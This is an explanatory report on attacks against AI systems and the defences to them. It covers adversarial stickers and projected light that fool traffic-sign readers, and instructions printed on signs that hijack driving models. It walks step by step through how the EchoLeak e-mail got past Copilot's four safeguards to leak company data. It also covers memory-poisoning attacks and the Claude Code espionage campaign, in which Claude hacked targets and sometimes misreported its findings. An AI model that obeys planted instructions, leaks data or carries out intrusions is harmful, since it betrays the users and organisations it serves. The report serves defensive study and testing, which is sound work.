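The guarantee works because an alteration moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap and the votes can't change suddenly. In the worst case, an alteration of length *r* lowers *p_A* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − *r*/*σ*) and raises *p_B* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p_B*) + *r*/*σ*). At a length of 0.64, the two are tied at 50 per cent.

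"Length" here means the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, which mathematicians call the ℓ2 norm. For the picture with 10,000 pixels, this gives:

| Change to the picture | Length | Within the radius of 0.64? |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.005 | 0.5 | Yes |
| One pixel by 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Every pixel by 0.01 | 1 | No |
| 1,900 pixels under a sticker by 0.5 | 22 | No |
| Random noise with *σ* = 0.5 | about 50 | No, though the model usually copes |

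The model in the last row gives the same answer for 90 per cent of random changes with a length of about 50, but its guarantee against deliberate changes ends at a length of 0.64.

Stickers are therefore far outside the guarantee, as are most rotations and changes of viewpoint. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to alterations of other shapes, but also a series of negative results about the method.

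The guarantee can also cover a wrong answer. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the radius that the procedure certifies around the wrong answer. If an attacker can alter a picture enough, the supplier's procedure may certify the wrong sign.

The supplier can only estimate the probabilities. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the true probability could be a little lower than 0.9. To be 99.9 per cent sure that it is not overstating the probability, the supplier should assume about 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.56. Testing 1,000 copies of each picture, at 30 pictures a second, would also require 30,000 runs of the model per second, a heavy load for a computer in a car.

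On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of the pictures against alterations shorter than 0.5. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, this limit lets an attacker change every value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. The mathematics is impressive, but a sign reader that has to withstand stickers can't rely on this guarantee.

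### What happened on real cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. For years afterwards, most studies attacked academic models, and it was unclear how well their results applied to cars on the market.

Wang and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions but did not work as well against other systems and functions, so the overall success rate was much lower than expected. Cars with the affected functions are still vulnerable despite the low average.

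One likely reason is that the attackers designed their signs using models they knew, and carmakers don't publish theirs. Another is that once a commercial system has recognised a sign, it keeps it in memory for a while, even if the camera no longer picks it up. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

A real sign is much harder to hide when a single correct reading is enough for the car to remember it. Suppose the camera takes 30 pictures on the way to a stop sign, and a sticker has a 95 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each one. If the pictures were independent, the sticker would hide the sign in all 30 only about 21 per cent of the time. A paper that counts individual pictures would report a success rate of 95 per cent for the same sticker.

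The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If the car misreads the attacker's poster as a sign in only 5 per cent of pictures, there is about a 79 per cent chance that it will do so at least once in 30 pictures.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this second kind of attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. With an image generator, they made pictures that look like logos or graffiti but that recognition systems classify as signs. They drove two production cars from different brands past these pictures, ten times for each arrangement, while someone in the back seat watched the display. In 97 per cent of the runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign that didn't exist.

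They also asked 121 people about pictures made to look like stop signs to a computer. Only 21 per cent thought they saw a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine one. People seem to depend mostly on the word "STOP". When the researchers generated stop signs without the word, only 19 per cent of people recognised them, but the model still recognised them in 82 per cent of cases.

The 97 per cent success rate on production cars is compatible with the low overall rate that Wang and colleagues found. Ma and colleagues used a newer method that carried over well between models, and they only tried to make signs appear. They tested the production cars on one sunny afternoon and counted what the display showed, not whether the car braked. In a separate simulation, the newer method made a car stop unnecessarily in all ten runs. Three older attacks never made it stop, which the researchers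 attributed mainly to the attacks' short range.

Other studies confirm that an attack can fool the model without changing how the car behaves. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites earlier work in which attacks caused a misdetection rate of more than 70 per cent in one component but had no effect on the complete driving system. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wore T-shirts with printed patterns and stood together so that a car would detect a stop sign. Several of these attacks fooled the model in many pictures without making the vehicle stop, and the study leaves the reason to future research.

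### Newer attacks and defences

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted a small rotating display with infrared lights in front of a sign. People can't see the light, but many cameras record it as red or purple. An attacker can switch the display on remotely when a particular car approaches. The researchers report high success rates against 12 image classifiers, with two signs and at distances of up to 20 metres.

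The camera has to keep its shutter open for at least one rotation. At 30 rotations per second, that is a thirtieth of a second, so the attack is mainly suited to dusk and night. The supplier can prevent it by putting an infrared-blocking filter in front of the lens. But some driver-assistance cameras use infrared to see at night, and they would lose that ability. For such cameras, Kühr and colleagues propose software that looks for the unusual colours.

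*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a defence called LAMDA. The researchers stuck two paper bars on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19 per cent of it, and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary models classified the photographs correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the same types of model with LAMDA were correct in 12. This is a clear improvement, but it comes from four photographs of one sign. The researchers did not design the bars to beat LAMDA, and they left testing against attackers with direct access to the model for later work.

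Some experimental driving systems use models that also process language, which makes them vulnerable to signs with written commands. The attack depends on the model reading the sign and following the command, so better image recognition wouldn't help. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) describe this in *CHAI* as indirect prompt injection in the physical world. Their attacks succeeded 81.8 per cent of the time against DriveLM, one of these systems, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*. In one example, the car turned left although people were crossing the road. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, doesn't consider this a danger to existing vehicles yet.

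### Testing for noise

Ordinary noise is easier to test than deliberate alterations because nobody chooses it to exploit the model's weak points. The supplier takes ordinary test pictures and disturbs them in standard ways. The best-known benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 kinds of disturbance, including blur, snow, fog and sensor noise, each at five levels of severity. If the sign supplier does the same with 2,000 pictures, it gets 150,000 disturbed ones.

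Suppose the sign reader's accuracy in fog is 99, 98, 96, 88 and 61 per cent at the five levels. The average of 88 per cent doesn't show the sudden drop at the fifth level, which is the most useful result. The supplier can tell carmakers that the product doesn't work in very dense fog, and switch it off when the camera's picture has too little contrast.

Artificial fog differs from real fog, so the supplier also has to do test drives in real fog. It should test combinations too, such as rain at night. It shouldn't train the model on exactly the disturbances it uses in the test, because good results might then show only that the model has adapted to those particular disturbances.

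Menon (2026) points out in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* that recognition can fail when something covers the sensor or the sign. Even a good model can't read a sign behind a branch, so the supplier should test whether it then reports nothing or gives a false reading.

Noise can also hinder attackers. Ma and colleagues' fake stop signs fooled their detector in 85.4 per cent of pictures taken on sunny days, but only 47.8 per cent of those taken at night. Because of the memory effect, the researchers still expect the attack to work on complete systems in the dark.

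### Bad inputs in operation

When the car is on the road, the supplier can compare sources, check whether readings are consistent over time, and let the system withhold a decision.

Comparing sensors works well for obstacles. As Ismail notes, a car that misses a stop sign can still sense the cross traffic and brake. The comparison works less well for the signs themselves, because laser and radar sensors can't read a printed number. A digital map is the obvious second source, but it won't include temporary speed limits at new roadworks.

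The sources also need different weaknesses. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how black-and-white stripes can make a camera system misjudge the distance to an obstacle. A system with two cameras estimates distance by finding the same point in both pictures, and when the stripes are identical, it can easily match the wrong ones. The two pictures may then appear to match perfectly and still give the wrong distance.

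A vote among several models does not stop every attack. Brink and colleagues explain that the attacker then needs an alteration that works on all the models, or at least most of them. In tests by Ma and colleagues, an older attack fooled the detector it was designed for 98.6 per cent of the time, but it fooled most of the seven others less than 7 per cent of the time, so a vote would have stopped it. The fake signs made by Ma and colleagues fooled seven of the eight detectors in at least 78 per cent of cases, so a majority vote would often have accepted the fake sign.

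Checks over time are good at removing brief errors. If the system accepts a sign only after five matching pictures in a row, a single reflection can't cause a false reading. But a poster that fools the camera in 83 per cent of the pictures will pass this check quickly, and so will mud that stays on the lens. A plausibility check is also useful, because real limits rarely fall from 120 to 5 km/h without a step in between. Ma and colleagues warn that sudden braking on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision.

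If the checks disagree, the system can refuse to decide. A dashboard display can stay blank. A car that drives itself needs a safe alternative, such as slowing down gradually and asking the driver to take over. The supplier shouldn't base the refusal only on the model's confidence, because an attacker can make the model very confident of the wrong answer. An attacker may also achieve his goal by triggering refusals, for example if every car refuses to drive past a certain billboard.

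To find the cause, the supplier can collect the doubtful readings from many cars. If one car has trouble everywhere, its lens is probably dirty. If fifty cars read "5" at the same spot where the map gives a limit of 100, the problem is at the roadside. The supplier can ignore that reading for now and ask the authorities to check the spot. Then it can add the pictures to its training data.

False alarms limit this kind of monitoring. If 100,000 cars each pass 200 signs a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces 200,000 reports daily. The supplier has to group these reports by place before anyone can look at them.

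### Why good detectors fail against adaptive attacks

Researchers often test a new detector only with attacks designed for a model without one, not with adaptive attacks. Feature squeezing, one of the methods that Brink and colleagues describe, shows why the results can be misleading. The supplier reduces the number of brightness levels in a picture, say from 256 to 8, compares the model's answers for the original and the simplified version, and raises an alarm if they differ. The rounding is meant to remove small alterations, and some attacks did fail against this method in tests.

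Rounding also hides the gradient. A tiny change to a pixel that disappears in the rounding has no effect on the answer, so an ordinary gradient search cannot tell how to change the pixel. This makes the defence look strong, although the harmful alterations may still exist. An attacker can get round this by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient, or by using a substitute model without rounding.

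The linear example shows why the attacker can succeed. With 8 levels, a change of 0.01 has no effect on most pixels. But if the brightness values are evenly spread, about 700 of the 10,000 pixels are so close to a rounding limit that they jump to the next level, a change of one seventh. Together, these jumps shift the score by 100*w*, as much as the attack does without rounding. The original and the simplified picture now give the same wrong answer, so there is no alarm.

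For other detectors, the attacker can include the alarm in his maximisation:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) − *λD*(*x* + *δ*), subject to the same limits

*D* is the detector's suspicion score, and *λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping it low. The attacker now searches for a picture that fools both the model and the detector. The detector makes this harder only if few alterations fool both, and the developers can't know that until someone has seriously tried to find them.

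The supplier has to give its testers full access to the system, including the weights, the detector and its alarm threshold. The testers should attack the whole chain from the camera to the brake, including the memory and the comparison of signs with the map, because a weakness in one part may not change what the car does, and a feature that protects against one attack, such as memory, may help another. When the supplier changes the detector, the testers have to design new attacks.

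The supplier also has to check that the attacks are effective. Testers who may change every pixel without limit can replace the 30 sign with an 80 sign, so their success rate has to reach 100 per cent. If it stays at 40 per cent, the search for successful alterations is faulty. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single large step, and testers who know the model's weights should do at least as well as those who don't. Otherwise, the defence has probably hidden the gradient, and the low success rate is little evidence of the product's resilience.

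## Instructions hidden in documents: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Fooling a road-sign reader requires searching for an alteration that works, but an attacker can try to manipulate a language model simply by writing down what he wants it to do. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that this worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. A single e-mail could make Copilot send a company's private data to a stranger. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

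### How one e-mail got the data out

Copilot works much like the fictional e-mail assistant. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats, adds what it finds to the model's input and writes an answer. Only employees can ask it questions, but outsiders can add text to the material it searches by sending an employee an e-mail.

The head of the research team describes the attack (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). The attacker sends a long e-mail that covers many everyday office topics, so that Copilot is likely to retrieve it for some later question. The e-mail contains an instruction to the reader to put the most sensitive information at hand into a web address. Security specialists call such an attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the e-mail or click on a link.

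The e-mail had to get past several safeguards. A filter checked incoming text for prompt injection, but this e-mail was worded as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common notation. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, because a browser loads images without a click and sends the whole address, including the stolen data, to the server that hosts the image.

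The browser accepted images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it was given, so it passed the data on to the attacker. Copilot normally names its sources, but the e-mail contained an instruction not to. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen at most a broken image as a sign of trouble.

The researchers found a permanent gap in each of the four safeguards and wrote a single e-mail that got past all of them. If four safeguards each stop 90 per cent of attacks and fail independently and at random, only 1 attack in 10,000 gets past them all. That calculation does not apply to an e-mail written to exploit a permanent gap in each safeguard.

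### The repair

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

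Most information about the repair is second-hand. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and less common links from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly lets customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in certain situations. This restriction restores a boundary between outside and inside text, but if Copilot ignores outside e-mails, it can't summarise a customer's complaint.

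Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers. Ravia makes the stronger claim that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft's statement is safer to rely on, because the attack was designed so that victims would not notice it.

Similar flaws have appeared since. ShadowLeak, which researchers reported in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed in early August, allowed hidden text in an e-mail to make ChatGPT's Deep Research function send out data from a user's Gmail inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request sending the data came from OpenAI's own servers, so the victim's company might find no trace of it in its logs. Microsoft's security notice *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (June 2026) records another flaw that could let an outsider obtain information from Copilot.

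### Why a model obeys a document

The attack worked because a language model receives instructions and the content it is meant to process in the same stream of text. The model has learned only from examples which kind of text it should usually follow, and a carefully worded e-mail can resemble that kind.

Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a database command into a form field, and the database would carry it out. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so the database never treats the entry as a command. Reddy and Gujral point out that such strict checks don't carry over to natural language, which has no fixed format. Microsoft (2025) calls indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of today's language models, and in its guidance for developers it recommends assuming that such attacks will happen.

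In a blog post about the discovery, Simon Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already found in a dozen products. In each case the system had access to private data, read text from strangers and had some way of sending data out. A supplier can stop this kind of theft by removing any one of the three. The e-mail assistant has to read strangers' e-mails and the buyer's documents to be useful, so its supplier should start by restricting how it can send data out. Even then, a planted instruction could make the assistant delete a message or write a misleading summary.

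### Filters, markings and training

The most obvious defence is a filter that recognises planted instructions before the model reads them. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested one that detected 83.2 per cent of indirect prompt injections and raised false alarms on 1.5 per cent of harmless texts containing suspicious words. These are good results for a filter, but it still missed about one injection in six.

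EchoLeak shows that a filter is likely to miss injections worded like ordinary office e-mail. "Please compile the project files for the auditors" can be a routine request or an attack, depending on who sent it and who acts on it. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections for training such filters are scarce.

A supplier can also mark untrusted text so that the model recognises it. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, has three variants. The software can put a random marker before and after the text, insert a special character between all the words, or encode the whole text in a form that the model can decode. In each variant, the model has standing instructions not to obey anything in the marked text.

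Marking gives the model information it would otherwise lack. However, the rule against obeying instructions in the marked text is also part of the input, and the model may fail to follow it. The encoded variant also requires a model that can decode long text without mistakes.

Another approach is to train the model to ignore planted instructions. *AgentDojo* is a widely used test in which an agent works on tasks such as handling e-mails while some of the data it reads contain injections. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) used its easiest tasks to test Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, before and after extra training:

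| Version of the model | User's task completed despite the attack | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.85% | 4.24% |
| Trained on good examples | 31.82% | 0.91% |
| Also trained on comparisons of better and worse answers | 28.18% | 0% |

The training helped, and the model also became better at its tasks. But the original model failed three quarters of the users' tasks, so it may also have been too weak to carry out many of the attackers' instructions. The percentages fit a test with 330 cases, in which successful attacks fell from 14 to 3 and then to none. With no successes in 330 attempts, the true success rate could still be almost 1 per cent.

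Filters, markings and training make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out. In 2025, most published defences against prompt injection failed under adaptive testing.

### Limiting what an injection can do

Microsoft therefore also uses measures that work even if the model has been fooled. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that route entirely, whatever text had caused the leak. It also blocked certain untrusted links. Such blocks can still have gaps, as EchoLeak showed, but a programmer can look for them in the code and close them, which isn't possible with a model's judgement.

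Permissions limit what an attacker can steal through Copilot, which can normally read everything that the employee using it can read. A customer can label its most sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. EchoLeak could not have exposed a file that Copilot couldn't read, though Ravia may be right that no administrator setting could have prevented the leak itself.

Microsoft requires the user's consent for some actions. For instance, Copilot can draft an e-mail in Outlook, but the user has to send it. This works as long as people read what they approve. Someone who has to confirm 50 steps a day will soon click "yes" without looking, so a supplier should require consent only for actions that matter.

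CaMeL, a design from 2025, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from decisions about actions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains how it works. One model plans the actions and receives only the user's request. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. A program called an interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

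Suppose a user tells the e-mail assistant, "Send Anna the total from yesterday's invoice." The first model writes a three-step plan: find the invoice, read the total and send it to Anna. The second model reads the invoice. If the invoice also contains an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to a stranger, the second model may be fooled, but it can only fill in the total. It can't add a step to the plan or change the recipient.

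The rules cover plans that depend on untrusted data. If the user writes "Send the contract to the address in this e-mail", the interpreter records that the address came from outside. It can then block the sending of a confidential file to that address or require the user's approval first.

AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 security cases (*AgentDojo*, 2024). CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than Spotlighting, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, or limiting the agent to the tools a task needs. It describes the reduction in completed tasks as "comparatively modest", and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls the performance comparable.

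How much a supplier loses by using CaMeL will depend on what its users ask for. CaMeL suits requests that the first model can plan in advance. "Deal with whatever this customer wants" is much harder, because the right steps depend on an e-mail that the planning model isn't allowed to read. The e-mail company should run a few hundred of its users' typical requests with and without CaMeL and count how many each version completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs.

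CaMeL also can't detect false data. If the invoice gives a false total, the assistant will follow its plan and send that total to Anna.

### How suppliers search for such flaws

Human red teamers can change their approach as they go, as the researchers behind EchoLeak did, although they worked outside Microsoft. The first version of their attack required the victim to click on a link. The second required the victim to accept an invitation to an unknown website, and the third required no action from the victim at all. If the researchers had stopped after the first version, they would have reported a much less serious flaw.

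In automated red teaming, a program runs many attacks, often with new wordings generated by a second language model. But such a program would be less likely than a person to notice that a Teams service on the approved list could forward data to any address.

Public competitions bring in many more people. More than 800 took part in LLMail-Inject, in which Microsoft invited participants to beat its defences against prompt injection. They produced over 370,000 prompts, and Microsoft published them all. Other suppliers can now use them to test their own filters, though attackers can study them too.

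Many suppliers of language models publish their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. These results may include the share of injection attempts that succeeded. Readers can compare two such rates only if they know whether the attackers could adapt to the defence, how many attempts they had, whether filters and other safeguards were switched on, and what counted as a success. The definition of success matters because a model that repeats a planted sentence does much less harm than one that sends out a password.

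The number of attempts makes a big difference. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

At a success rate of 1 per cent, an attacker who sends 100 e-mails has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the rate falls to 0.1 per cent, he needs about 1,000 e-mails for the same chance.

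Real attempts are rarely independent. If 1 wording in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, an attacker who keeps repeating a failed wording gains nothing, but one who tries all 100 will succeed. Suppliers should therefore state in their system cards whether they measured the success rate by repeating the same attack or by trying different ones.

Repeated attempts can also help the defender. If a filter recognises 83.2 per cent of injections and its errors are independent, it has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of missing five in a row. The e-mail company can therefore notice and block a clumsy attacker. A careful attacker would first take out his own subscription and practise on his own mailbox, so the company should also look for alarms in accounts where the sender and the recipient seem to be the same person.

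### Planted memories

An ordinary injection usually lasts only as long as the conversation. Many assistants now store facts and past tasks in a long-term memory. In an attack called memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false entry into this memory, where it may influence answers weeks later. As with a doctored document, deleting the entry removes its direct influence.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can tamper with an agent's memory without direct access to it. In the attack, called MINJA, the attacker uses the agent like any other customer. The agents in the study stored past requests and their own reasoning in a memory shared by all users, and looked up the most similar records as examples for new requests.

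In one test, the attacker asked a medical agent about patient A and added a remark that A's data were now stored under patient B. The agent accepted this and saved its reasoning. The attacker then repeated similar requests, gradually shortening the remark until the stored request looked normal. When a doctor later asked about patient A, the agent found these entries, copied their reasoning and looked up patient B.

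Dong and colleagues tested a medical agent, a shopping agent and an agent that answered exam questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2 per cent of the attempts to plant an entry succeeded, and 76.8 per cent of the later requests about the victim went wrong as the attacker intended. The second figure ranged from 57 per cent with one set of patient records to 98.9 per cent with the shopping agent.

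In January 2026, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that these conditions were idealised, because a medical system in daily use would already contain many correct entries. They repeated the attack on a medical agent, first with an empty memory and then with six correct entries, two of them about the same patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62 to 6.67 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94 to 0 per cent with a small Llama model.

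The objection has some force, but it is based on a single pair of patients and only two planted requests, whereas MINJA used 15. The original study had also tested ordinary use, though with requests that didn't concern the victim. When these requests increased from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent for one set of patient records, but stayed above 80 per cent for the other set and for the web shop. Correct entries about the same person seem to protect best, so a newly admitted patient, who has none yet, would be most at risk.

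The simplest protection against MINJA is to give each user a separate memory, so that an attacker would have to take over the victim's account. But an assistant can also pick up false entries from the web pages and e-mails it reads. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) mentions an earlier attack through web pages that worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times. Removing duplicates from the memory would prevent that attack, but one that needs only a single entry is harder to stop.

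A researcher at the security company Forcepoint gives an example (Faizan, *Beyond Prompt Injection*). An assistant reads a web page about travel delays that contains a hidden sentence naming the attacker's company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant stores this as a fact and recommends the company a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled.

So far, this method seems to appear mainly in researchers' demonstrations. A security specialist quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* says attackers don't use it widely yet.

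### Scoring memories by their source

In 2026, Faizan proposed giving every new memory a risk score before the assistant stores it. The software considers how trustworthy the source is and adds points for warning signs:

| Warning sign | Points |
|---|---|
| Wording meant to influence later behaviour, such as "from now on" | 30 |
| A contact or company that the organisation hasn't dealt with before | 30 |
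| Contradiction of an existing memory | 40 |
| A sensitive subject, such as bank details | 20 |

Suppose the e-mail assistant reads a message with an unknown contact address that says, "From now on, please pay Miller Ltd at our new bank". If the assistant's memory contains Miller's old account, the message gets all 120 points, and the assistant can reject the entry or ask the user. A genuine message about a new account might get the same score, so the user should call Miller at the number he already has.

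Faizan hasn't published measurements of how well this works. The scores are easy to understand, but an attacker can avoid some of the points by choosing his words carefully. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a system that judges trust by content alone can give a confident false statement a high score. It recommends scoring the source and the content separately and using the lower score, so that a convincing e-mail from a stranger is trusted no more than its source allows.

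Karunanidhi tested such methods on planted text that contains no instruction. He added three simple false statements to an assistant's memory for each of 120 questions, for example that a user had 15 playlists when the correct number was 20. These 360 statements made up 1.2 per cent of the memory. The share of correct answers fell from 85 to 30 per cent. The filter that had found 83.2 per cent of prompt injections rejected none of the false statements. To recognise the one about playlists as false, it would need the correct number.

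The system, which Karunanidhi's own company develops, also ranked memories by their source, but at its normal setting this had no measurable effect. A memory from a trusted source could rank above one from outside only if the outside memory's similarity to the question was less than 0.175 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. The false statements repeated the wording of the questions, which raised their similarity by 0.32 points.

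Karunanidhi then gave the source more weight. In simplified form, the score became:

score = 0.45 × similarity − 0.245 if the memory comes from outside

This worked against the attack. Even in a test where most of the outside memories were harmless, it raised the share of correct answers from about 32 to 70 per cent. But the penalty is so large that it also pushes good outside memories down the ranking. A customer's e-mail that matches a question almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.9, scores 0.16. A loosely related note by the user, with a similarity of 0.4, scores 0.18 and ranks higher. When the correct answers came from outside, the system retrieved none of them, and only about 4 per cent of its answers were right.

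This would be a serious problem for the e-mail assistant, since much of what its users want to know is in other people's e-mails. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for outside memories instead of lowering their scores, but he hasn't built this yet. If the assistant looks up ten memories for each question, it might allow at most three from outside. An attacker could still fill those three places, so the assistant should also tell the user where each statement comes from.

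*Forget to Improve* (2026) reports more encouraging results for agents that share memories. Planted entries from one agent misled another in 62 to 64 per cent of cases. Taking the source of entries into account reduced this to 3 per cent, with no loss of accuracy. However, the study used small models, and the system could recognise the planted entries by their source, so the results don't cover Karunanidhi's problem of useful information from untrusted senders.

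All these methods depend on the system recording the source correctly. An assistant may summarise a stranger's e-mail and store the summary as its own note, which then looks trustworthy. Karunanidhi cites a proof by Louck that no defence based on the content or history of a memory is safe against this laundering, unless the system ties each entry to its original source when it is written.

The e-mail company should therefore label every summary with its least trusted source. If it later discovers a planted entry, it can use the labels to find and delete everything the assistant learned from that sender, including the summaries. Without the labels, it might have to erase the assistant's whole memory for that user.

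## Misuse of a hosted model: the espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

Criminals can do harm with an AI system without tampering with it, by paying for an account and asking the model for help. A supplier that hosts its model runs it on its own servers, so it can at least see the requests customers send. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had caught spies using its language model, Claude, to break into companies and government agencies.

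### What the spies did and how Anthropic noticed

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic, which labelled the group GTG-1002, confirmed a handful of break-ins.

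The operators had built a program around Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software. When an operator entered a target, the program divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing a client's defences. Genuine testers do the same jobs with the same freely available tools, so each job looked legitimate on its own.

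In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an attack program and getting into the target's system. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Claude spent another two to six hours copying and sorting a database. However, its results sometimes included passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check them.

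Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath that this was within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity. His statement is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the record of a December 2025 hearing. Anthropic's automatic detection systems include classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "cyberattack", and systems that use YARA rules to search for patterns known from malware. One of these systems raised an alarm, and people began to investigate immediately. Graham doesn't specify which system it was, but Anthropic's report attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack, so the alarm was probably not triggered by a single request.

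Over the next ten days, the investigators closed accounts as they identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They used Claude to analyse the large amount of data and passed technical traces of the attack to partners, including other AI companies. Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks and began developing a system to recognise autonomous attacks earlier.

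Two weeks gave the attackers enough time to do real damage. In Anthropic's examples, breaking in and emptying a database took between three and about ten and a half hours, including the operator's reviews. Closing the accounts didn't remove the intruders from their victims' networks. In one case Claude had created a hidden user account for later access, and the group had apparently handed its access to other teams. The warning was probably the most useful part of the response for those victims, because only they could lock the intruders out.

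### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. Anthropic's summary of the same title mentions perhaps four to six important human decisions in each hacking campaign. Graham compared Claude to a ten-person team working under one human operator.

In the example of the break-in, the operator's review took only a few per cent of the time. But the estimate of Claude's share of the work, 80 to 90 per cent, doesn't include the effort of building the program around it. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built this program and that doing so was the hardest part.

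Several outside experts considered the figure too high. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, argued in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that existing scripts could have saved the attackers a similar amount of work. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in AI, thought that Anthropic had probably overstated the autonomy but was still concerned because such tools make espionage easier. Anthropic corrected its summary the day after publication. It had first written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a much less remarkable speed for a computer program.

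The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which other companies would need to check whether the same group had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these with technology firms, research laboratories and other organisations with which it had agreements, but didn't want to make them public. Those partners can search their own systems for the indicators, but other companies can't, and independent researchers can't verify the account. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said the report lacked details such as the prompts, the failures and how often people had to intervene.

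heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the announcement a "marketing stunt". Anthropic does have a commercial interest in showing that its model is powerful and that its monitoring works. But most of these critics question how new or how autonomous the attack was, and they don't claim that Anthropic invented it.

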